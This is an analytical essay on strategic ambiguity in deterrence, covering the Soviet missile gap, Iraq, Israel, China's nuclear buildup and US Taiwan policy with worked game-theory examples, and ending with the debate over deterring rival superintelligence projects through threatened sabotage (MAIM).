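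American fears of Soviet weapons in the 1950s are the usual example of vagueness causing an arms race. Soviet secrecy left Western analysts with little information. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, observers counted 28 new long-range bombers. By most later accounts, there were about 18, and ten of them had flown past twice. American analysts later forecast as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960.

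The missile gap began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His son later recalled asking how he could say that when the country had only a few, and Khrushchev answering that what mattered was what the Americans believed.

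| | What US intelligence forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy bombers | Up to 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four launchers in 1961 |

The United States built many more bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union. Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956, and by 1960 the country had about 1,700 strategic bombers. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

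Soviet secrecy left a wide range of possible missile numbers, and Khrushchev's bluff drew attention to the top of that range. Bluffing didn't win him much, since the Western powers stayed in West Berlin despite his ultimatums.

Neither is enough to explain the American build-up. The armed services had much the same evidence but came to very different conclusions. In mid-1961, the Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy thought it had only a few. Democrats, including Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, used the supposed missile gap against President Eisenhower. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet bases since 1956. But he didn't want to reveal the flights, so American secrecy also helped the fear persist.

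The US build-up also continued after the fear of a missile gap had faded. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown US intelligence that the gap did not exist, and a senior Pentagon official announced American superiority the next month. The Kennedy administration still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech explaining the build-up, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and that a planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case rather than the most likely one. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

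McNamara's statement is about as close as a defence minister has come to describing the maxmin rule. It also shows that knowing a rival's capability may not be enough, because satellite photographs could show how many launchers the Soviets had, but not what their leaders meant to build next. McNamara was defending his own decisions, though. At other times he said he had settled on 1,000 missiles because Congress wouldn't have accepted fewer, while the Air Force wanted far more. Vagueness gave supporters of a build-up their best argument, but some of them would have wanted the missiles anyway.

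People remember the missile gap because the American forecast of Soviet missile numbers was far too high. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in the 1970s that for years after the gap proved false, American forecasts were usually too low. Someone who studied only that later period might conclude that planning for the worst was sensible.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. It obstructed UN inspectors, who left in December 1998. After that, other governments could not tell whether Iraq still had such weapons. American analysts also had reason to fear the worst, because inspectors had found after the Gulf War that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than the analysts had realised. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological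 weapons.

Under threat of invasion, Iraq let the inspectors back in in November 2002. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons but couldn't account for everything Iraq had once held. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the search afterwards found no stockpiles either.

Baliga and Sjöström used Saddam's Iraq to illustrate deterrence by doubt, but doubt about his weapons didn't protect him from the United States. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would respond. If so, the uncertainty he hoped would deter Iran also alarmed the United States. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied captured Iraqi records, doubts that he was bluffing by the end. She describes a government that feared punishment if it admitted its past lies, and officials who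 had trouble convincing anyone, including one another, that the weapons were gone.

How much the doubt mattered in Washington is also disputed. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A government that thinks this way will react badly to vagueness. But overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials would probably have favoured an invasion even knowing the stockpiles were gone. For them, the uncertainty helped persuade others. Iraq's vagueness probably won over some people who would otherwise have opposed the war, and so helped to bring on the attack, though nobody can say whether their opposition would have prevented it.

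### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by 1967. It says only that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir are thought to have reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon, and that Washington would stop pressing it to give up the programme.

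The responses of Israel's neighbours have more than one possible explanation. In the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt threatened war if Israel acquired the bomb, but he did not start one for that reason. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, when their leaders had good reason to think that Israel already had nuclear weapons. Supporters of Israel's policy point out that both countries were fighting for territory that Israel had captured in 1967 and made no serious attempt to go further. But Egypt's army would also have been exposed to Israeli aircraft beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. In 1991, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, starting days after Baker's warning to Aziz. On 2 February, after the attacks had begun, Cheney, then defence secretary, publicly suggested that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons if Iraq used chemical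 ones.

The evidence on racing is just as mixed. Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. Israel's silence about its arsenal may have helped, since a declared arsenal would have made Egypt's decision harder to justify at home. But Egypt has refused to join the treaty banning chemical weapons, citing Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all pursued nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb, but each had other enemies or ambitions.

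Israel's neighbours have long been sure that it has nuclear weapons, so they may be responding to the arsenal rather than to Israel's ambiguity about it. Israel's silence leaves them unsure mainly about when it would use the weapons. The silence also spares other governments from responding in public to something they all know, a benefit that none of the models of vagueness discussed so far includes.

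### China and the United States in 2026

China has both used nuclear ambiguity and faced it. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought twice on their river border, and Soviet leaders put missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses the episode to illustrate how hard it is to read a government's nuclear intentions when it deliberately keeps its words and actions ambiguous. Later that year, Soviet hints that Moscow was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites reached Beijing through foreign governments and the press. China agreed to border talks, and in October its leaders left the capital because they feared a surprise attack.

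Soviet pressure brought Moscow some talks, but it also led China to build up its arms. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China rushed a warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before testing it fully, and that the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. The border fighting would have worried Beijing even without Soviet nuclear hints, so the hints were only partly responsible for the buildup.

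Other countries are now trying to guess China's nuclear plans. Zhang puts its arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimated about 600. China has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields since 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. An official Chinese paper of November 2025 repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first and doesn't take part in arms races. It also repeated that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, without explaining why that minimum had doubled.

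China has said little about why it is expanding its nuclear arsenal, and American officials and analysts have proposed several explanations. Some think that China wants an arsenal equal to America's, some that it means to coerce its neighbours, and others that it is preparing for a limited nuclear war. Zhang, who worked from Chinese-language sources, thinks the main reason is fear that the United States could destroy most of China's small force in a first strike and shoot down the rest. China had built its older force to deter the Soviet Union. Its leaders began to see the United States as the main adversary after 2011, and they decided on the size of the new force in 2015 and 2016.

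Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives politics more weight. His 2024 Carnegie report describes a mixture of insecurity and ambition, in which Xi Jinping first expected relations with Washington to worsen and later saw an existential threat. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), he calls Chinese nuclear restraint a myth. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises that essay as saying that Chinese leaders thought their apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to shake American confidence.

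These explanations lead to different predictions. If China mainly wants to be able to hit back after a first strike, the build-up should slow once it can, although Zhang warns that this depends on how many interceptors and accurate missiles the United States builds. If China mainly wants respect, the build-up has no obvious stopping point. A cautious American planner who can't tell which explanation is right will plan for the second, and recent experience encourages this. In 2020, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double in ten years. China passed 400 within about two years, so in this case the worst-case planners were closer to the truth.

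Misperception on both sides adds to the problem of China's silence. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that the United States and China are drifting into competition because each misreads the other, often without knowing how its own policies look from outside. Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a state is by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. The United States refuses to rule out such use, partly because of the calculated ambiguity it once adopted toward Iraq. It also says it wants to limit the damage an enemy could do in a nuclear war, which Beijing takes as a plan to fight one. Washington sees both policies as sensible precautions and thinks China, like any nuclear power, would threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war.

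China has clearly promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but American strategists don't trust that promise enough to base their plans on it. Semafor reports Zhao's observation that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know what the country's nuclear strategy is. Those officials couldn't reassure an American visitor even if they wanted to.

The mistrust has begun to affect policy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to Digi24's *Amenințarea nucleară a Chinei și „catastrofa” ce planează asupra relației cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, Washington declined to renew it because it didn't want to accept limits that didn't apply to China. Russia's suspension of its participation in 2023 was another difficulty. The article describes a spiral in which Beijing's refusal to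 negotiate or disclose more feeds American distrust, and the United States responds by strengthening its nuclear forces and missile defences. On Zhang's account, those forces and defences determine how much China builds.

The same article reports some evidence for the opposing argument. Beijing thinks a strong arsenal will make Washington treat it as an equal and leave its main interests alone, and American officials have been more careful about those interests since President Trump returned to office. China's growing strength may be deterring the United States while its secrecy encourages an American build-up. Trump's wish for trade deals could also explain the officials' caution.

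Secrecy also makes accusations hard to answer. In February 2026, a senior State Department official accused China of secretly carrying out a low-yield nuclear test in June 2020. *China's Secret Nuclear Expansion Sparks Alarm Before Xi's White House Visit*, an article hostile to Beijing from the advocacy group AMAC, concedes that this accusation and its other evidence don't prove a wider secret testing programme. In July, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. China called the launch routine, and Australia called it destabilising. Kristensen and colleagues think the missile was probably a JL-2, which can't reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines.

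## Taiwan policy: a vague commitment heard by two audiences

In most of the nuclear cases, a government was vague to influence an opponent, but the United States is vague about Taiwan to influence two governments that want opposite things from it. China claims the island, which has its own elected government, and reserves the right to take it by force. Washington wants Beijing not to attack and Taipei not to declare formal independence, which might provoke an attack.

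### What the United States has promised

On 1 January 1979, the United States recognised the government in Beijing and broke off formal relations with Taipei. It also gave notice that it would end its 1954 treaty to defend Taiwan. Congress responded that spring with the Taiwan Relations Act, which declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including a boycott or embargo, would be of "grave concern". The Act commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against it, but does not require it to use that capacity. If a threat arises, the president and Congress are to decide on appropriate action.

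No statute or executive order establishes the rest of the policy, although every president since Nixon has more or less followed it, according to ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity*. Washington doesn't promise Taipei that American forces would respond to an attack, or Beijing that they wouldn't. It also leaves open how they would respond, according to the political scientist Charles Glaser (2025).

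The United States may have no decision to hide. In 1995, Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had served in the Pentagon, told Chinese officials, "We don't know what we would do, and you don't", because it would depend on the circumstances. *The Taiwan Question* (Payne, 2021) cites the remark to explain how the policy was meant to deter. If Nye was right, Chinese spies had no secret plan to find, and the United States resembles the players in Sass's thesis who don't know their own next move.

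Supporters of the policy say its purpose is dual deterrence, or restraining Beijing and Taipei at once. Chang Liao and Fang (2022) trace it to an alliance dilemma. A strong commitment could drag the United States into a war it doesn't want, while a weak one could tempt China to attack. The first risk is an example of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear some of the consequences. A Taiwanese government sure of American help might spend less on its own defence or move closer to independence.

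### Each side's worst case

Beijing's worst case is that the United States fights, and Taipei's is that it doesn't. If both can only place the chance that it would fight somewhere within a wide range, and both follow the maxmin rule, Beijing plans on the highest chance in that range and Taipei on the lowest.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* (Stanca and Porcellacchia, 2023) models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller state against another great power. Neutrality invites aggression, and protection leads to moral hazard. In the model, the strategy that deters most is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense. Under that strategy, China holds back as if the United States would defend Taiwan, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

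An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Taipei prepares seriously for an invasion only if it plans on less than a 40% chance of American help. Leaving Taiwan alone is worth 0 to Beijing. If the United States stays out, an attack is worth 20 to Beijing when Taiwan is unprepared and 10 when it is prepared. American intervention lowers each of these values by 40.

| Chance that the US would fight | Beijing plans on | Taipei plans on | Taipei prepares | Value of an attack to Beijing |
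| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known to be 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 10 |
| Known to be 30% | 30% | 30% | Yes | −2 |
| Known to be 60% | 60% | 60% | No | −4 |
| Known to be 100% | 100% | 100% | No | −20 |
| Between 20% and 60% | 60% | 20% | Yes | −14 |
| Between 0% and 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes | −30 |

If Beijing and Taipei both know the chance that the US would intervene, Washington must choose between a strong commitment and a well-prepared Taiwan. If they know only a wide range for that chance, Washington gets both. But a firm promise deters Beijing better than a range of 20% to 60%. In this example, vagueness deters better than the promise only if Beijing can't rule out a chance of intervention above 75%.

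The effect also holds when both sides are somewhat less cautious, up to a point. Suppose the range runs from 0% to 100% and each side puts three quarters of the weight on its worst case. Beijing then plans on 75% and Taipei on 25%. Taipei prepares, and an attack is worth −20 to Beijing, the same as under a firm promise. But if each side weights the two ends equally, both plan on 50%, Taipei doesn't prepare, and Beijing would not lose on average by attacking.

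Stanca and Porcellacchia also found that only a great power sufficiently stronger than its competitor can use the ambiguous strategy. Once China is about as powerful as the United States, it can offer security guarantees too. If Taiwan plans on getting no American help, it may then find a Chinese offer attractive. To keep Taiwan from changing sides, the United States makes a clear commitment and accepts somewhat weaker deterrence. They suggested that this also explains why great powers take on more allies as they approach parity, which happened with NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

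That result matters because China has been catching up. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, says the conventional military balance across the Taiwan Strait has shifted in China's favour, making American threats less credible. Stanca and Porcellacchia expected the United States to abandon ambiguity soon, but Glaser was still describing an ambiguous commitment two years later. In Stanca and Porcellacchia's model, the great power gives a guarantee because it wants to keep Taiwan on its side. A great power that cares less about Taiwan, or doubts that it could win, may respond to parity by promising less.

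### A superpower that won't say whom it will punish

Sass takes another example of vagueness restraining two sides from the game theorist Joseph Greenberg. It also appears in her work with her supervisor, Frank Riedel. Two small countries, A and B, are negotiating with the help of a superpower. A chooses war or peace first, and if it chooses peace, B then chooses war or peace. If war breaks out, the superpower doesn't know which country started it. It then punishes one country and supports the other.

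| What happens | Superpower punishes A | Superpower punishes B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses war | A 0, B 9, superpower 1 | A 9, B 0, superpower 0 |
| A chooses peace, B chooses war | A 3, B 9, superpower 0 | A 6, B 0, superpower 1 |
| Both choose peace | A 4, B 4, superpower 4 | A 4, B 4, superpower 4 |

Suppose both countries know the probability P that the superpower would punish A. Starting a war is worth 9(1 − P) to A, so A prefers peace, which is worth 4, only if P is above 5/9. Starting a war is worth 9P to B, so B prefers peace only if P is below 4/9. No value of P deters both countries, because raising P makes war less attractive to A but more attractive to B.

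So without ambiguity, the only equilibrium ends in war. The superpower punishes each country half the time, A starts the war half the time, and B starts it whenever A doesn't. On average, A and B get 4.5 each and the superpower gets 0.5.

Suppose the superpower leaves P ambiguous, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the maxmin rule, A assumes a 70% chance of being punished, and so does B. Starting a war then has an expected payoff of only 2.7 for either, so both choose peace. The superpower gets 4, and it has no reason to change its policy because it never has to punish anyone. A and B each end up slightly worse off than they would have been, on average, in the war.

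With this range, each country chooses peace as long as it puts more than about 64% of the weight on its worst case, so neither has to be extremely cautious. Peace would also follow without ambiguity if each country believed that it was the one likely to be punished. Sass notes that some other theories without ambiguity also allow peace in this game. Britain's vagueness in 1914 had the opposite effect because Germany and France each expected the answer that suited it.

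Greenberg had in mind the talks between Israel and Egypt that the United States mediated after their 1973 war. Henry Kissinger, who led the mediation, later wrote that both governments feared being punished if the talks broke down, and that this fear helped the talks succeed. Sass treats this as early evidence for her theory, but it is one participant's account of his own success and doesn't show how either government judged the odds.

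The case for vagueness also depends heavily on the superpower not knowing who started the war. If it knew, it would gain by punishing the country responsible, and A and B, both aware of this, would choose peace without any vagueness. In a war over Taiwan, it would probably be obvious who fired first, but Washington might not be able to tell whether Taipei had provoked the attack, or might disagree with its allies about it.

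### Whether Taipei and Beijing behave as predicted

Taipei has sometimes planned for a war without American help, though not always in ways that Washington wanted. Taiwan began a secret nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and continued parts of it after the defence treaty ended. The United States forced Taiwan to close it in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected. The programme started while the treaty was in force, so even a formal guarantee had not removed Taipei's doubts.

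Taiwan's defence spending is harder to reconcile with the theory. It fell from about 5% of national income in the early 1990s to about 2% in the 2010s, while China's armed forces grew rapidly. A government planning on no American help would probably have spent more. In August 2025, President Lai Ching-te set a target of 5% by 2030. The new target fits the theory, since Donald Trump had by then cast doubt on American help, but he had also pressed Taiwan to spend more.

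Taiwan's choice of weapons matters as well as how much it spends. According to Glaser, the United States wants it to adopt a "porcupine strategy" based on small, mobile weapons, which would make the island hard to conquer and give American forces time to arrive. War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensibility of Taiwan’s New Defense Strategy* (2021) blamed strategic ambiguity for Taipei's reluctance. It argued that Taiwan couldn't defend itself without American help and didn't know whether it would get any, so it had designed its strategy to make American intervention as likely as possible, even though its forces wouldn't last as long.

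The idea that vagueness makes an ally look after itself faces a serious objection. In the example above, nothing Taipei does affects the chance of American help. If its choices can raise the lowest chance in the range, a maxmin Taipei may spend its money on that. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) compares the two governments to players who each pursue their own interest and both end up worse off. Washington may withhold a promise because Taipei might relax, and Taipei may hold back from the porcupine strategy because it has no promise.

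The danger of moral hazard may also be smaller than supporters of dual deterrence assume. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay agree that alliances can make allies take more risks, but argue that this can deter an aggressor, who must expect a target with an ally's resources to fight back. A confident Taiwan might then be harder to intimidate, as long as it didn't declare independence.

Beijing hasn't attacked, but it may have had other reasons for restraint. The policy has also been clearer at some times than at others. In 1995 and 1996, after Taiwan's president visited the United States, China fired missiles into the waters around the island, and Washington eventually sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In 2003, Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, planned a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. President George W. Bush, with the Chinese premier beside him, publicly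 opposed any attempt by Taiwan's leader to change the status quo. In both crises, Washington was clearer with the side it most wanted to restrain, so the restraint that followed isn't good evidence that vagueness alone works.

### The case for a clear promise

President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said the policy hadn't changed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said Beijing urgently needed to work out which statements to believe. Joshua Rovner, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, thought such statements mattered little, because nobody in a real crisis would search old speeches for clues about American resolve.

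Supporters of "strategic clarity", meaning a clear promise, usually argue that the conditions that made the policy work no longer exist. Brookings' *The Case for Greater Clarity and Less Ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* describes the policy as part of a Cold War bargain with a weak China aligned with the United States against a common adversary. China is now able to use force and has more incentive to do so, and vagueness may lead it to underestimate American resolve. Persuasion's *When Ambiguity Is No Longer Strategic* adds that leaders surrounded by flatterers may convince themselves that the United States won't intervene.

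These arguments assume that Beijing isn't a maxmin planner, one that judges each option by its worst case. A maxmin Beijing would plan on intervention until it could rule it out, so vagueness couldn't make it overconfident. If Beijing gives more weight to its best case, it might well attack when a clear promise would have stopped it. The experiments on ambiguity can't show which of these describes China's leaders.

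Defenders of the policy reply that a clear commitment would also be dangerous. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* warns that Beijing might respond to a promise with a blockade, nuclear threats or an attack, and that specifying what would trigger a U.S. response might invite Beijing to do everything short of that. It also concedes that a vague commitment is a weaker deterrent because it leaves the United States free to back down. China already pressures Taiwan with actions short of war, often called gray-zone tactics. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) treats some of these as more likely than a full invasion. A promise to fight an invasion wouldn't by itself do much about them.

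A clearer promise can't make up for a lack of military strength. In *Deterrence Through Ambiguity*, Mei and Liu distinguish a defender who lacks the capacity to retaliate against an attack now from one who can't credibly promise to retaliate against a future attack. If China doubts that the United States could win, a clearer promise won't remove that doubt. Vagueness also may not preserve the United States' freedom of action for long. The Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* argues that an attack could raise the stakes so much that the United States would have less choice than it had expected.

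Under Trump, the policy has moved away from clarity. In December 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) published a warning that the new US National Security Strategy had softened its language on China and focused on trade and negotiation instead of systemic rivalry. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that treating commitments as bargains gives Washington leverage in negotiations but encourages opponents to look for signs that the US lacks the will to fight.

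Not every kind of doubt supports the case for vagueness. In the invented example, suppose such statements lower the range from 20–60% to 0–20%. Taipei still prepares, but an attack is now worth 2 to Beijing, so Beijing attacks. Statements like Biden's might instead raise the range to 50–90%. Taipei would then stop preparing, and an attack would be worth −16 to Beijing instead of the original −14, so deterrence would barely improve.

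Kristofer Seibt, writing for the US Army War College, thinks deterrence might hold even if Beijing doubts American willingness to fight, because a crisis could get out of control, as in Schelling's rocking boat. But he warns that this would depend on how Chinese leaders judged the risk.

Some of the debate is about how Taiwan's people would respond to a clear American commitment. *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity* (Wang, 2025) discusses the claim that it would raise unrealistic expectations of American support and strengthen calls for independence. Polls have long found that most Taiwanese want to keep some version of the status quo, so those calls would start with fairly few supporters.

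Another political scientist, Austin Horng-En Wang, and his colleagues tested a policy called "dual clarity" in a survey experiment with Taiwanese respondents. In its usual form, the United States would promise to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack and say just as clearly that it would not if Taipei declared independence. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Wang works, the policy affected respondents in a similar way to strategic ambiguity and might reduce the uncertainty. If so, the United States could restrain Taipei without being vague.

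Dual clarity resembles the version of Greenberg's game in which the superpower can tell who started the war. It works only if Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as provocation, and Beijing's definition is probably broader than Washington's. The survey also shows only how citizens of Taiwan might react, not how Chinese leaders might.

### An unclear promise about AI

The United States could be similarly vague about AI, for example by hinting, but not promising, that it would respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack on an ally. If both the rival and the ally were cautious, the rival would plan on an American response and the ally would keep up its own defences.

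The ally might also build its own advanced AI, as Taiwan once tried to build nuclear weapons, which would add another competitor to the race. Or it might copy Taiwan's defence strategy and try to make American help more likely. If the rival's AI were nearly as good as America's, the rival could offer the ally a better deal. Stanca and Porcellacchia's condition that the guarantor be clearly stronger would no longer hold.

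A vague promise to share AI with allies would be harder to sustain than a vague promise to defend them. An ally may go decades without finding out whether the United States would fight for it, but it soon finds out whether it has access to a model. A rival can avoid a US military response by not attacking, but its restraint can't stop the United States from sharing AI with its neighbours. In the worked model, the prospect of such sharing would raise the rival's chance of being dominated, and so make racing more attractive.

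The Taiwan comparison does not apply when a leader faces a single rival worried about the leader's capabilities. Washington is vague about Taiwan because any threat to Beijing is also a promise to Taipei. If Greenberg's superpower faced only country A, it could announce that it would certainly punish A for starting a war, and A would choose peace. With one audience, a credible clear threat does at least as well as a vague one. If the leader is vague about its power rather than its response, no ally's caution offsets the rival's alarm.

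Beijing also knows roughly what it gets by leaving Taiwan alone, partly because Washington has repeatedly told it that the United States doesn't support Taiwanese independence. A rival that stops racing to build AI has no comparable assurance about what a leader with a decisive advantage would do to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could provide one, either by convincing adversaries that it wouldn't want to "trample" them or by making it difficult or impossible for itself to do so. Both approaches require the leader to be clear about its intentions.

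## Vague red lines for superintelligence: the dispute over deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for deterring an AI rival relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would disable a rival's AI project rather than let it produce a superintelligence they couldn't match. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker would also be destroyed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

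Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means, because such projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to protect. A state that understands this will expect rivals to stop any project aimed at dominance before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that deterrence will work once those powers recognise it. They hope it will delay superintelligence until states have better ways of checking one another's work.

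*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals spell out an escalation ladder rather than leave their responses vague. The ladder runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each side's willingness to act should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a war. The paper also says rivals should see enough of one another's data centres, for example through inspections, to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. It advises states against fortifying data centres, because a rumour of fortification might be enough to convince a rival that a bid had begun.

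The trigger for sabotage is less definite than the punishments on the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. Their clearest example is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, rather than helping human researchers as they do now. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

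### A line that rivals can't easily see

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three are about the red line. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and the line must be clear enough to communicate.

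Abecassis thinks a red line at automated AI research does badly on all three. It comes very late, perhaps days or weeks before a decisive advantage, which leaves little time to notice and respond. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a conflict. A developer can reach the line without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers, who know more than a foreign intelligence service does, can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it.

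AI development may already have entered the grey area. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI's crucial role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of a self-reinforcing process.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state can't enforce a red line it can't monitor, and under this plan it can monitor the line only after its threat has worked. The state could avoid this problem by making a threat unrelated to AI, but he expects other states to resist that as blackmail.

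The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a fuller case about monitoring in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He gives four reasons why rivals will misjudge each other. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Breakthroughs may come faster than intelligence agencies can report them. The work is spread across many companies and sites. And spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring can itself provoke a crisis.

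Arnold warns of false alarms and missed warnings. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead. He describes a fearful government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough and has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking. Some invented losses show how ambiguity affects that choice:

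| | Rival is about to break through | Rival is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government waits | Loses 100 (missed warning) | Loses 0 |
| Government sabotages the project | Loses 20 | Loses 20 (false alarm) |

Suppose the government would lose 100 from a breakthrough and 20 from retaliation if it chose sabotage, which is certain to work. If it puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10%, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it waits. If it can say only that the chance is between 2% and 30%, under the maxmin rule it assumes the worst case, 30%. Its expected loss from waiting is then 30, so it chooses sabotage. It may still think 10% is the most likely figure, and if that figure is right, nine in ten such attacks would be false alarms.

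Each government may also attack first because it expects the other to reason in this way. Arnold adds that MAIM gives both sides a motive to spread false information understating their progress. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile forces to deter the Americans, but a state that fears sabotage wants to look weak. Its rival knows this and will discount any sign of weakness, so modest public results will do little to lower the rival's highest estimate of its progress.

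Hendrycks replied to these critics with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since the government in the table would face the same choice if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do. If that cut the cost of sabotage from 20 to 8, the government would attack on its 10% estimate alone, even without ambiguity. With the cost still at 20, the inspections they recommend would keep the government from attacking if they lowered the top of its range below 20%.

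### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Even a government that knew where the line was might cross it. Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes a forbidden act fail, from punishment, which makes a state regret the act even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, and he expects it to delay the project rather than make it fail, because developers can repair the damage and resume. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though he notes that the sample is small.

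Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods than a recursion. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would have good evidence of its intentions.

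The threat also has to be one that a government would carry out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, name seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The first is a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and they see no equivalent event in AI development.

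They add that a rival might deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader thinking of sabotaging an American project would therefore face a vague nuclear threat, and might rather risk American domination than attack.

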